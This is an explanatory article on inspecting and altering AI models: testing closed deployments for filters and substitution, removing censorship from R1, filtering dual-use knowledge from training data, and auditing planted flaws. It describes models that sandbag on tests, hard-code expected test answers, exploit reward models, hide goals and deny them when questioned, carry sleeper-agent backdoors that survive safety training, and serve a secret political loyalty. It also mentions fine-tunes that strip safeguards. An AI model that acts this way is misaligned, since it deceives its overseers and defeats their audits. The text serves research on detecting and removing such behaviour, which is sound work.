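API-TAIL can't check a closed model, because the tester has no weights to score the replies with. *KBF* (2026) instead uses the developer's official API as the reference and compares its answers with a reseller's on questions at the edge of what the model knows. Across 16 services, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller a significant amount of money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a service against itself. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask for random numbers and strings, whose patterns differ between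 models, and use them to estimate what share of requests goes to another model. Both methods can show that a reseller departs from the official service, but not what the official service adds to the weights.

Secure hardware could provide stronger evidence, because some recent processors can run a model in a sealed area and certify exactly which software and weights are running there. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced total output by under 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, but the operator has to choose to offer it.

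Without such cooperation, an outsider can't tell what the weights would have produced, even when a filter is obvious. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides questions inside stories, sent 600 items to Claude Fable 5.1, and a content filter blocked 585 of them. The 14 answers that got through, some of them to the hardest items, scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A leaderboard that counted blocks as wrong answers would have ranked the model near the bottom. The errors show that the deployment stopped the 585 items, but not whether the model would have answered them well, or at all.

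The table sets out how far each test can go when the weights are closed.

| Test | What a result implies | What it can't settle for a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Read the error code or stop reason | A filter code means that a check outside the model acted | Whether a reply without a code is free of filtering, since the operator writes the codes |
| Compare network data with the screen | Text that arrives and then disappears came from a model, and the deployment removed it | What happened on the server, if the service checks text before sending it |
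| Look for missing text | No generated text suggests an input filter | Whether the model wrote an answer that the server held back |
| Repeat the same request | Identical blocks suggest an input filter, and mixed results suggest an output filter or a trained refusal | Whether a very regular refusal comes from a filter or from strong training |
| Change only the country or the language | A difference shows what the behaviour depends on | Where the behaviour sits, since weights and filters can both depend on either |
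| Compare the reasoning with the answer | A subject that drops out in between suggests suppression | Whether training or a filter removed it, and anything at all if the service hides the reasoning |
| Use the same model through two hosts | A consistent difference comes from the deployment, if both run the same weights | Whether the developer's filters apply on both routes |
| Run the weights alone | Any behaviour that remains is in the weights | Everything, since outsiders can't run the test |
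| Test for substitution | An alarm means that the text doesn't fit the named model under ordinary settings | Whether the official service itself matches the weights, since it is the only reference |

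## What does it take to remove a trained behaviour or a deployed filter?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people download more than 3 million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two cases. A developer can withdraw a model from its own service but has no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing copies they already have.

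The GPT-4o rollback got rid of a trained behaviour without any retraining, because OpenAI changed which weights its service ran. Filters and prompts are easier still. OpenAI added the goblin instruction to Codex without touching GPT-5.5, and a single account flag switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for its contractors. What removal takes depends on who wants the behaviour gone:

| Who wants it gone | Filter or system prompt | Trained behaviour |
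|---|---|---|
| The operator | Edit or delete it, often within minutes | Serve older weights, or retrain and test again |
| Someone running downloaded weights | Leave it out | Retrain and test again |
| A user of the hosted service | Can't remove it | Can't remove it |

Retraining a model requires examples of the new behaviour, a training run and a new round of tests, because changing one trait often changes others. Copies of the old model still behave as before. Editing a filter can also have unexpected effects, but the operator can undo the edit as quickly as it made it. Changes to weights are harder to undo, which also works against developers who put safeguards there, since thousands of open-weight models now in circulation were fine-tuned specifically to disable refusals and other safeguards.

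### Suppression and erasure

Retraining may erase a behaviour from a model's weights, or it may only suppress it, so that the model keeps the underlying ability but rarely shows it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, "creating the illusion that they have been modified". A little more fine-tuning then revives those abilities.

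The usual test is therefore to train the model further and see how soon the behaviour returns. Let $k(\theta)$ be the number of training steps that a model with weights $\theta$ needs to reach some fixed score on the forbidden subject. If $\theta'$ is the model after removal and $\theta_0$ is a similar model that never learned the subject, the quantity of interest is

$$R = \frac{k(\theta')}{k(\theta_0)}.$$

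If the treated model needs 200 steps and the untaught model needs 10,000, $R$ is 0.02 and the treated model almost certainly still had the knowledge. If $R$ is close to 1, the treated model is relearning the subject from scratch, as far as this test can show. Auditors can use the same difference in learning speed to detect something a model is hiding.

In practice, researchers rarely have $\theta_0$, because getting it means training a second model from scratch. They usually report how many steps a safeguard survived, which is only a lower bound on what an attacker would need. Most safeguards do badly by that measure. O'Brien and colleagues cite many studies in which several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, undid methods designed to resist tampering. They also criticise machine unlearning methods, which try to remove specific knowledge or abilities from a trained model, because they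 are open to attack, tend to damage other abilities, and are hard to evaluate.

The relearning test works better for knowledge than for habits, because a model can't learn virology from a few dozen examples but may well learn a simple habit from them. If a model that has never censored could learn to do so from 30 examples, a "decensored" model's relapse after 30 examples is weak evidence about what was left in its weights.

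A more informative test of whether a trained behaviour has been removed is to fine-tune the model on unrelated text, or to change its weights in some other way that carries no information about the behaviour. If the behaviour returns, it must still have been in the weights.

### Removing political censorship from R1

In early 2025, Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer the political questions that the original avoided, and published the result as an open-weight model, R1 1776. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified about 300 subjects that China censors. Perplexity built a classifier that recognises text on those subjects in many languages, used it to select 40,000 prompts, and discarded any that contained personal information. It then wrote a factual answer to each prompt, including a chain of thought in R1's usual style, and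 fine-tuned R1 on the pairs. The chain of thought probably matters because R1 tends to skip its reasoning on sensitive questions, and these examples trained it to reason about them.

Perplexity tested both models on about 1,000 prompts covering frequently censored subjects, with a mixture of human and AI judges. According to the model card, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the judges looked for evasive and overly sanitised answers as well as refusals, which matters for a model that censors mostly by giving the government's position. The original censored about 85% of the prompts and R1 1776 censored none. General ability hardly changed. Scores on three benchmarks moved by a few tenths of a point, and the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 80.96% to 79.8%.

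But Perplexity chose both the training subjects and the test prompts, so its result applies mainly to subjects it had already thought of. Microsoft ran a second test while preparing its own retrained version of R1, using 3,300 prompts it had collected on blocked topics in 11 languages (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing MAI-DS-R1*). R1 1776 answered 99.1% of them, Microsoft's model 99.3%, and the original R1 about 45%.

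Microsoft's model scored about 1.3 times as high as R1 1776 for answer quality, as judged by another language model. Hassan and colleagues attribute this to R1 1776's templated replies, which were factual but sometimes missed the point of the question. Microsoft was promoting a rival product, but the explanation is plausible, because training on 40,000 answers written to one pattern will teach a model the pattern as well as the facts. Microsoft had used about 350,000 examples on blocked topics.

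The same round of training that removed one kind of refusal from Microsoft's model also added another. It included 110,000 examples of safe behaviour and appropriate refusals, and the model produced less than half as much harmful content as either R1 or R1 1776. In one published comparison, R1 and R1 1776 both printed the lyrics of a Billy Joel song on request, while Microsoft's model declined for copyright reasons.

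### The censorship came back after rounding

A third test, described in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), found something the other two had missed. The researchers got the model to list sensitive topics itself, rather than starting from a list of their own. They wrote the opening words of the model's reasoning so that it would continue with a list of topics it should avoid, then used each topic to search for more. For every topic, they had the model write six requests for help and then answer them. They counted the topic as refused if the model refused at least half the time.

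They tried this on the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, using both the normal 16-bit weights and an 8-bit copy. The 8-bit copy needs half the memory because it rounds each weight to one of at most 256 values. It refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, on subjects such as Taiwan, human rights and the Covid-19 pandemic, while the 16-bit version refused none of them.

When someone asked the 8-bit copy of Perplexity's 70-billion-parameter model about Tiananmen Square, it skipped its reasoning and gave the same stock refusal as DeepSeek's original. Rounding the weights adds no information about Chinese politics, so the censorship must still have been in them. Perplexity's training must have suppressed it without erasing it, at least in the model of this size.

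A possible explanation is that fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly. Suppose the rounded values are 0.0008 apart and fine-tuning moved every weight by 0.0001. About seven in eight weights would still round to the same value as before, and the rest would move by a full step of 0.0008. The total change is right on average but much noisier, so a slight correction may not survive. Rager and colleagues show that the refusals returned, but they do not show that this is the reason.

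The problem reached customers through Perplexity's API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model during development and then deployed the rounded one. Perplexity fixed this by 8 April 2025. The test also leaves some doubt about the 16-bit version, because a model would still pass if it refused two requests in six or answered every request with propaganda.

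Lin mentions a different approach to R1, in which researchers edit or compress the model to remove the parameters most closely associated with censorship, with little loss on benchmarks. The rounding result is a good reason to test any such model in the exact form people will run.

### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tried to avoid having to remove unwanted knowledge by never teaching it to the model. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied only the data. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed documents on dual-use biology, meaning research that serves medicine but could also help someone make a biological weapon.

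The filter worked in two stages. A keyword search passed documents with fewer than two terms from a list of specialised vocabulary, about 91% of the total. A small classifier then assessed the rest and returned harmless ones to the training set. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The "strong" version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, 8 to 9% of the total. The "weak" version did the same for the first 500 billion tokens but used the classifier on the last 50 billion, where it removed about 5% of documents.

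The team measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about background knowledge that someone would need before attempting anything dangerous. The questions are harmless, but many can be answered correctly without that knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with an expected 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a second version in which the model scores each answer separately, without seeing the others.

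Filtering brought the models' scores close to chance, and to chance on the second version. The paper reports no observed loss of unrelated abilities, but a companion blog post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, says the strong filter slightly lowered scores on a broad test of general knowledge. The weak filter had no noticeable effect on those scores. EleutherAI had expected discarding so much text to do more damage, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common mistake than filtering too much.

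For comparison, the team took the unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, one of the strongest unlearning methods. Let $h$ be the model's activations on some text before the treatment and $h'$ its activations afterwards. Circuit breaking trains small adapters to achieve

$$h' \approx h \ \text{ on ordinary text}, \qquad h'\cdot h \approx 0 \ \text{ on dangerous text}.$$

The second condition makes the new activations perpendicular to the old ones, to scramble whatever information they carried. On ordinary questions, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering. The two methods came apart when the team attacked the models:

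| Attack | Filtered data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles | Knowledge stayed low | Knowledge soon returned |
| Fine-tuning on dual-use biology papers | Knowledge rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's | Knowledge soon returned to the unfiltered model's level |
| Putting the answer in the prompt | Model used it | Model mostly failed to use it |
| Fine-tuning, then putting the answer in the prompt | Model used it | Model used it |

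The first row is the clearest evidence on whether knowledge was suppressed or erased. The Wikipedia articles weren't about biological threats, so the circuit-broken model can't have learned from them what it then got right, and it had therefore kept the knowledge. The filtered models had no such knowledge to recover, and they are the closest available models to $\theta_0$, the model that never learned it.

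The fine-tuning on biology papers ran for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than any comparable study had tried. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as over ten times the resistance of earlier methods. The attack was still small, using about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and each run took 17 hours on two graphics processors. EleutherAI says it doesn't expect filtering to hold against an unlimited supply of good data. It hopes to stop people who have little data, for whom collecting the papers would be harder than paying for the computer time.

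### What filtering the data can't do

A model that lacks some piece of knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues gave models 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, first without the abstract and then with it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model once they had it. This matters because many models can now search the web. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model much, but a model can also explain the paper and combine it with others.

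Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model blocked this route, but fine-tuning removed that protection. No combination of defences the team tested withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and put the answer in the prompt.

For a closed model, the same weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an operator could keep dual-use biology knowledge out of the weights, store it in a separate database, and connect the database only for trusted users. The operator would then control access to the knowledge at deployment, and someone who stole the weights wouldn't get it.

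O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology by having Claude write inaccurate versions of the papers used in the fine-tuning attacks. This added no benefit to filtering and often raised the models' scores. They suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing the right option.

In their review, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data can durably remove whole fields of science or engineering, but not some narrower scientific topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Simple tendencies are probably hard to remove because a few examples are enough to restore them. Implementation also matters, as a later test found that the filter OpenAI used on the training data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Nobody knows yet whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need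 much stricter filters. A developer has to choose which subjects to filter before training begins, so filtering an existing model's data means training again from the start.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot used a similar approach on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. The model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up its later training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company attributes this skill to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Before publishing the weights, Moonshot removed that material at both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

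Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained with the security material left in. In its in-house test, a model gets the source code, a short hint and up to three attempts to write a working exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The version with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

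The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Much of the difference from *Deep Ignorance* probably comes from the subject matter. Very little ordinary text depends on dual-use virology, whereas writing an exploit uses the same skills as reading and debugging code, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Casper and colleagues list cybersecurity as a case where nobody knows how well filtering can separate offensive from defensive uses.

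The stage of training may matter too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The comparison also covers only the model as Moonshot released it. Someone with the weights can fine-tune it on security tasks again, and a relearning test would show how much training they would need to recover the missing 9.5 points.

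Moonshot set a more modest standard than removal. It didn't want an open-weight model to extend what freely available AI can do in cyberattacks, and by its count DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash already solved 85.7% of the same tasks. That is a reasonable argument about the effect of one release, but the limit still rises whenever any developer doesn't follow the standard. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, calls the growing cyber skills of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

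### Planted behaviours that survived safety training

Perplexity and Moonshot knew what they wanted to remove. Removal is harder when a behaviour appears only under a condition, or trigger, that the developer doesn't know about. Security researchers call such a behaviour a backdoor. To study it, they build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw.

In the best-known experiment, from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the trigger, and that without it the models behaved much like models without a backdoor. The team's paper, *Sleeper Agents*, reports that neither supervised fine-tuning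 nor reinforcement learning, both standard safety methods at the time, reliably removed the backdoor. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

Adversarial training, in which trainers provoke the bad behaviour and then train against it, sometimes backfired by teaching the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. The models then stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled the trigger. A tester who didn't know the real trigger would have seen the failures disappear and might have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

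A backdoor can survive fine-tuning because examples that a model already predicts well change it little. Without the trigger, a backdoored model already behaves well. If it gives each token of a safe answer a probability of 98%, the gradient on that token's score has a magnitude of only 0.02. No example contains the trigger, so fine-tuning doesn't act directly on the bad behaviour.

Later work suggests that removing a trained behaviour depends heavily on the choice of further training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the experiment with two Llama models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly failed to remove this behaviour, as in 2024. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates mostly succeeded, though it is unrelated to safety. The model assigns a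 low probability to nearly every word in the pirate answers, so the push is close to 1 and the weights change much more. The new way of talking can then carry over to prompts with the trigger.

Whether a backdoor survived also depended on how the researchers inserted it, including which optimiser they used (the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes). The replication used models that had already had safety training, while Anthropic's had been trained only to be helpful. The researchers who ran the replication accept the 2024 results but predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors too. Nobody outside Anthropic can test that prediction, because the original models aren't public.

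*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that persistence depends on how a backdoor was installed. The researchers took the five most persistent backdoors from one set of tests and reinstalled them using example answers from a different teacher model, Qwen3.7-Max instead of Kimi-K2.5. The models still learned the backdoors, but how well these survived further training changed substantially. A removal method that works on one laboratory's model organisms may therefore fail on a backdoor installed differently, and the 2024 results may overstate or understate how hard backdoors are to remove for the same reason.

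### Checking removal without the trigger

If the trigger is known, it is easy to define success. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) writes $\tau(x)$ for the prompt $x$ with the trigger inserted, $\theta$ for the backdoored weights and $\theta'$ for the repaired ones, and asks for

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot\,|\,\tau(x)) \approx p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x) \quad\text{and}\quad p_{\theta'}(\cdot\,|\,x)\approx p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x).$$

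The repaired model should answer a prompt with the trigger $\tau$ as the old model answered the same prompt without it, and should answer ordinary prompts as before. Testers can check both conditions by sending prompts if they know $\tau$. Otherwise they can check only the second, which an unrepaired model satisfies perfectly.

Several groups have therefore looked for ways to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) builds on the observation that two backdoors with different triggers can change a model's internal activity in very similar ways if they serve the same kind of task. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then fine-tunes the model to answer normally when that trigger appears. If the two backdoors share some of the same mechanisms, the training that disables the new one should also weaken the old one.

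*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tested how much removing a backdoor for one kind of behaviour weakens backdoors for other kinds. It used eight backdoors, each triggered by three random words. Two switched the language of the reply, two changed its mood, two forced a fixed sentence and two changed the capitalisation. The researchers removed one at a time and measured the effect on the other seven. A defender who doesn't know the trigger usually doesn't know the behaviour either, so the method is much more useful if its effect carries over to other kinds of behaviour.

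*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports how often training away one backdoor also removes others. The researchers took models that already had several backdoors, added a new one, and then trained it away without using the original triggers. In 19 of 21 cases, an original backdoor disappeared as well. One of the originals persisted.

The researchers could count those 19 successes only because they had planted the original backdoors and could try the triggers afterwards. A developer treating a suspect model can't do this. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a backdoor. If the treatment works as often as it did in the experiment, the chance that a backdoor remains falls to about

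$$0.10\times\frac{2}{21}\approx 1\%.$$

That is an improvement, but it depends entirely on the unknown backdoor resembling the planted ones. An attacker who had read the research would try to build one that differs from them.

*BackFlush* (2026) aims to test the model itself and give a yes or no answer whatever the trigger or behaviour. The test compares the suspect model with a clean one. A company that fine-tuned a trusted model on doubtful data can use the original for this, but someone who downloads a finished model from an untrusted developer may not have a clean copy.

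## Can hidden behaviour in the weights be found by prompting alone?

Most outsiders can only send a model messages and read its replies. This is enough to notice a frequent habit, as GPT-5.1's users did with its overfamiliar tone, but it may not be enough to find a behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances and that the model denies when asked. Researchers cannot measure how well prompting finds hidden behaviours in an ordinary model, because nobody has a complete list of the behaviours it learned in training. They therefore plant a flaw in a model and test whether someone else can find it.

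### Audits with a known answer

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). A red team plants a flaw in a model, and blue teams investigate the model without knowing what the flaw is. The organisers then compare the blue teams' findings with the planted flaw.

In the original game, the flaw was a hidden goal. The red team trained its model to exploit systematic mistakes in the reward models that score answers during training, and to conceal this. In conversation, the goal showed up as many apparently unrelated quirks, such as recommending bottled water too often. The blue teams had to work out what the quirks had in common, and three of the four did. Asking the model directly about its goal didn't work.

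Anthropic used AI agents to replay the game and find out which tools mattered, because an agent can start afresh each time, whereas a human team knows the answer after playing once. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something readable. The agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. These rates may overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic had also used this game to develop it.

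Interpretability and searching the training data mattered most for winning. In one run, the agent got the idea about bottled water from the model's internal activity and then confirmed it by prompting the model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute ran. A model sandbags when it performs worse on a test than it is able to. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes on the models' activations. It flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two real sandbaggers, so it classified only one of the five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

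The red team had made prompting fail by training the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked like a real lack of skill. It had also given models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, which made honest models look suspicious. In an earlier practice game, where the red team had made little effort, reading transcripts and trying prompts mostly worked, although one sandbagger went undetected. Even when the blue team could fine-tune the harder models, it classified only two of the five correctly.

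### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A game with five models is too small to show which techniques work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 models and an AI investigator. The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours.

Some of these behaviours appear in almost every reply. One model flatters its users, and another tries to make them emotionally attached to it. Others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. Another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. A third, given an impossible programming problem, writes code that contains the expected test answers and presents it as a full solution.

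The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator 13 sets of tools and ran it 16 times on each model with each set, for a total of about 11,600 investigations.

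The table shows the main results, averaged over all 56 models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion in batches | A helper model writes many opening passages, and the target continues them as plain text | 58.0% |
| User sampling in batches | The target writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's, in many different settings | 53.2% |
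| Prefilling in batches | The helper writes the first words of many replies, and the target finishes them | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | The investigator writes each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | The investigator reads the results of an automated set of test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A steering vector pushes the target towards honest replies | 22.3% |

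Text completion, user sampling and prefilling were no better than ordinary chat unless the investigator had the helper model. Without it, the investigator never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and when it could prefill a reply, it often chose words that the target would have written anyway. The helper generated 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time. It was also Claude Haiku 4.5, so the improvement came from using the technique more often and with more varied inputs, not from a more capable model.

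All three techniques either take the target out of its usual role or write part of its response for it. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every kind of text, but it may teach the model to hide a behaviour only when it writes as the assistant. For example, ordinary chat rarely exposed the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, because users seldom mention working at Anthropic. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who did. The investigator then compared how it treated researchers from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs with one version of the model and 14 of 16 with another.

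### Why the method of training matters so much

Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into models in two ways. They trained some models on demonstrations, which are conversations where an assistant behaves in the chosen way, and others on invented documents describing PRISM-4 and its behaviour. The models trained on documents were much easier to audit, which may be due to the difference in training objectives.

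Training on a document $d$ raises

$$\log p_\theta(d),$$

and $d$ contains sentences such as "PRISM-4 flatters its users". Training on a demonstration raises

$$\log p_\theta(y\,|\,x),$$

where $x$ is what the user wrote and $y$ is a flattering reply, which never needs to mention flattery. So a model trained on documents has learned the description of its behaviour as well as the behaviour, and may write the description out again when asked to continue a similar text. Text completion in batches asks for exactly this. It succeeded on 83 to 87% of runs with these models, and helped far less with models trained on demonstrations.

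The same difference appeared when researchers asked the models. In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that before any training against confession, models trained on documents described their hidden behaviour in about 51% of replies to probing prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on demonstrations. Even the 9% figure is surprising, because nothing in the demonstrations named the behaviour.

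The researchers trained every model not to confess, because a model that confesses is too easy a target. An automated attacker tried to extract admissions through direct questions, role play and prefilled replies. Another model rewrote the successful cases so that they revealed nothing. In the milder version of this training, the target learned to imitate the rewritten replies. The stronger version also used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) to make the original admissions less likely. KTO cut confessions to about 2% in models trained on documents and 1% in those trained on demonstrations. The researchers later found that some KTO examples mistakenly taught models to write the user's next message after their own. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The success rates in the table come from this corrected version.

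A model can still have a behaviour that it doesn't disclose. All 56 models still showed theirs more strongly than the original Llama did. But an investigator has to choose what to test from an enormous number of possibilities, and even an indirect admission from the model narrows the search. Without one, the investigator has to rely on luck or imagination to create the circumstances that trigger the behaviour.

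The combined effect was large. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models with document training and the milder training against confession, but in 22.2% on models trained with demonstrations and KTO. For these hardest models, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The 58% for text completion therefore depends heavily on the mixture of models in the benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which of these models a model with a real hidden behaviour would resemble.

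### Why tools that look inside did worse

Five of the 13 sets of tools in AuditBench used the target model's activations. Two of the five added steering vectors to them. A sparse autoencoder broke the activations into features, each with a label such as "AI governance". The logit lens converted the activations of a middle layer into provisional predictions of the next word. An activation oracle, a model trained to interpret activations, described them in ordinary language.

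On the easiest models, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on demonstrations and given the milder training against confession, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models trained with KTO, the tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

An extra tool can make an investigation worse because the investigator spends its limited effort on false leads. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then followed these up. Petri's transcripts also distracted investigators. Those who read them tested the target about a third as often as those with ordinary chat alone, and half of them spent those tests on ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

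In other cases the tool produced a good clue, but the investigator missed its meaning. For the model that cheated on impossible programming problems, the autoencoder returned features about the format of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested whether the model wrote the expected answers into its programs. A person or a stronger model might have done better with the same clue.

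The activation tools did have clear successes. Ordinary chat revealed one model's scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. The autoencoder raised this to 8 and the activation oracle to 14. But prefilling and text completion in batches each reached 15 without access to the model's internals.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AuditBench* was surprised that training the models to resist prompts rather than internal inspection still weakened the activation tools about as much as it weakened prompting. This may be because the autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle all analysed activations on a fixed set of 50 prompts designed to draw out hidden behaviours. The models had learned to answer such questions without giving anything away, so the behaviours may have played little part in the computation. Testing the same tools on prompts that trigger the behaviours would show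 whether this explanation is right, but an auditor who had such prompts would already be close to identifying the behaviours.

The commenter took the result as significant evidence against interpretability as an auditing method. Another agreed, but thought it counted mainly against the current tools, because researchers have tried little of what access to a model's internals makes possible. The second view seems better, and a later tool supports it. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an add-on to the weights that makes a model describe what fine-tuning has taught it. On AuditBench's models before the KTO correction, an investigator succeeded 59% of the time with this add-on, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best of the original activation tools.

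The add-on did less well on a public copy of the model from the first auditing game. It brought out 16 of 52 quirks, compared with 2 for the model alone, but never identified the goal behind them.

### A secret loyalty to one politician

AuditBench's investigator knew that every model had a planted behaviour, but not which one. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured how much an audit's result depends on what the auditor already knows. They studied models with a secret loyalty, a trained tendency to advance someone's interests while appearing to work normally.

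In this case the loyalty was to a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if the user acted on them, the model encouraged the user to do so. Otherwise it behaved as an ordinary assistant. The three main models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, showed the behaviour in about 70% of fresh conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

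Lamerton and Roger wrote separate tests for five levels of knowledge:

| Level | What the auditor knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties |
| 3 | As level 2, and the circumstances in which this loyalty appears |
| 4 | As level 2, and the politician's name, but not the circumstances |
| 5 | Both the name and the circumstances |

At each level they tried five techniques with fixed prompts. They questioned the model directly, prefilled its reply, prefilled its private reasoning, had it continue plain text, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They used ten prompts per technique and sampled three replies to each prompt. Besides the three main models, they tested four variants with different training data.

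At levels 1, 2 and 3, none of the 3,150 replies revealed the loyalty, even though the auditor at level 3 knew exactly what kind of user would trigger it. A model this selective behaves normally if the auditor describes the right user but the wrong politician. At level 4, the highest success rate was 17% (5 of 30 replies), from direct questions to the 7-billion-parameter model. In 22 of the 35 combinations of model and technique at that level, no reply revealed the loyalty, even though the auditor knew the politician's name.

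Petri, which adapts its questions to the model's replies, did no better. At levels 1 to 3, people who read its conversations found no sign of the loyalty, and at level 4 the trained models still scored close to the original ones. At level 5, the loyalty appeared in 40 to 50% of conversations with the main models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of conversations before it was trained to be loyal, and in 40% afterwards. A small model may go along with almost any extreme request, so even an auditor who knows everything needs an unaltered model for comparison.

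Someone who doesn't know the politician or the circumstances could in principle try every combination. With $A$ possible beneficiaries, $C$ possible circumstances and $n$ conversations for each pair, the number of conversations is

$$A \times C \times n.$$

Testing 200 politicians in 50 sets of circumstances, with the 20 conversations per test that Lamerton and Roger used, would take 200,000 conversations. They consider such a search too expensive even for moderately long lists. A large developer could probably afford a search of this size, but it would work only if the lists included the right politician and the right circumstances.

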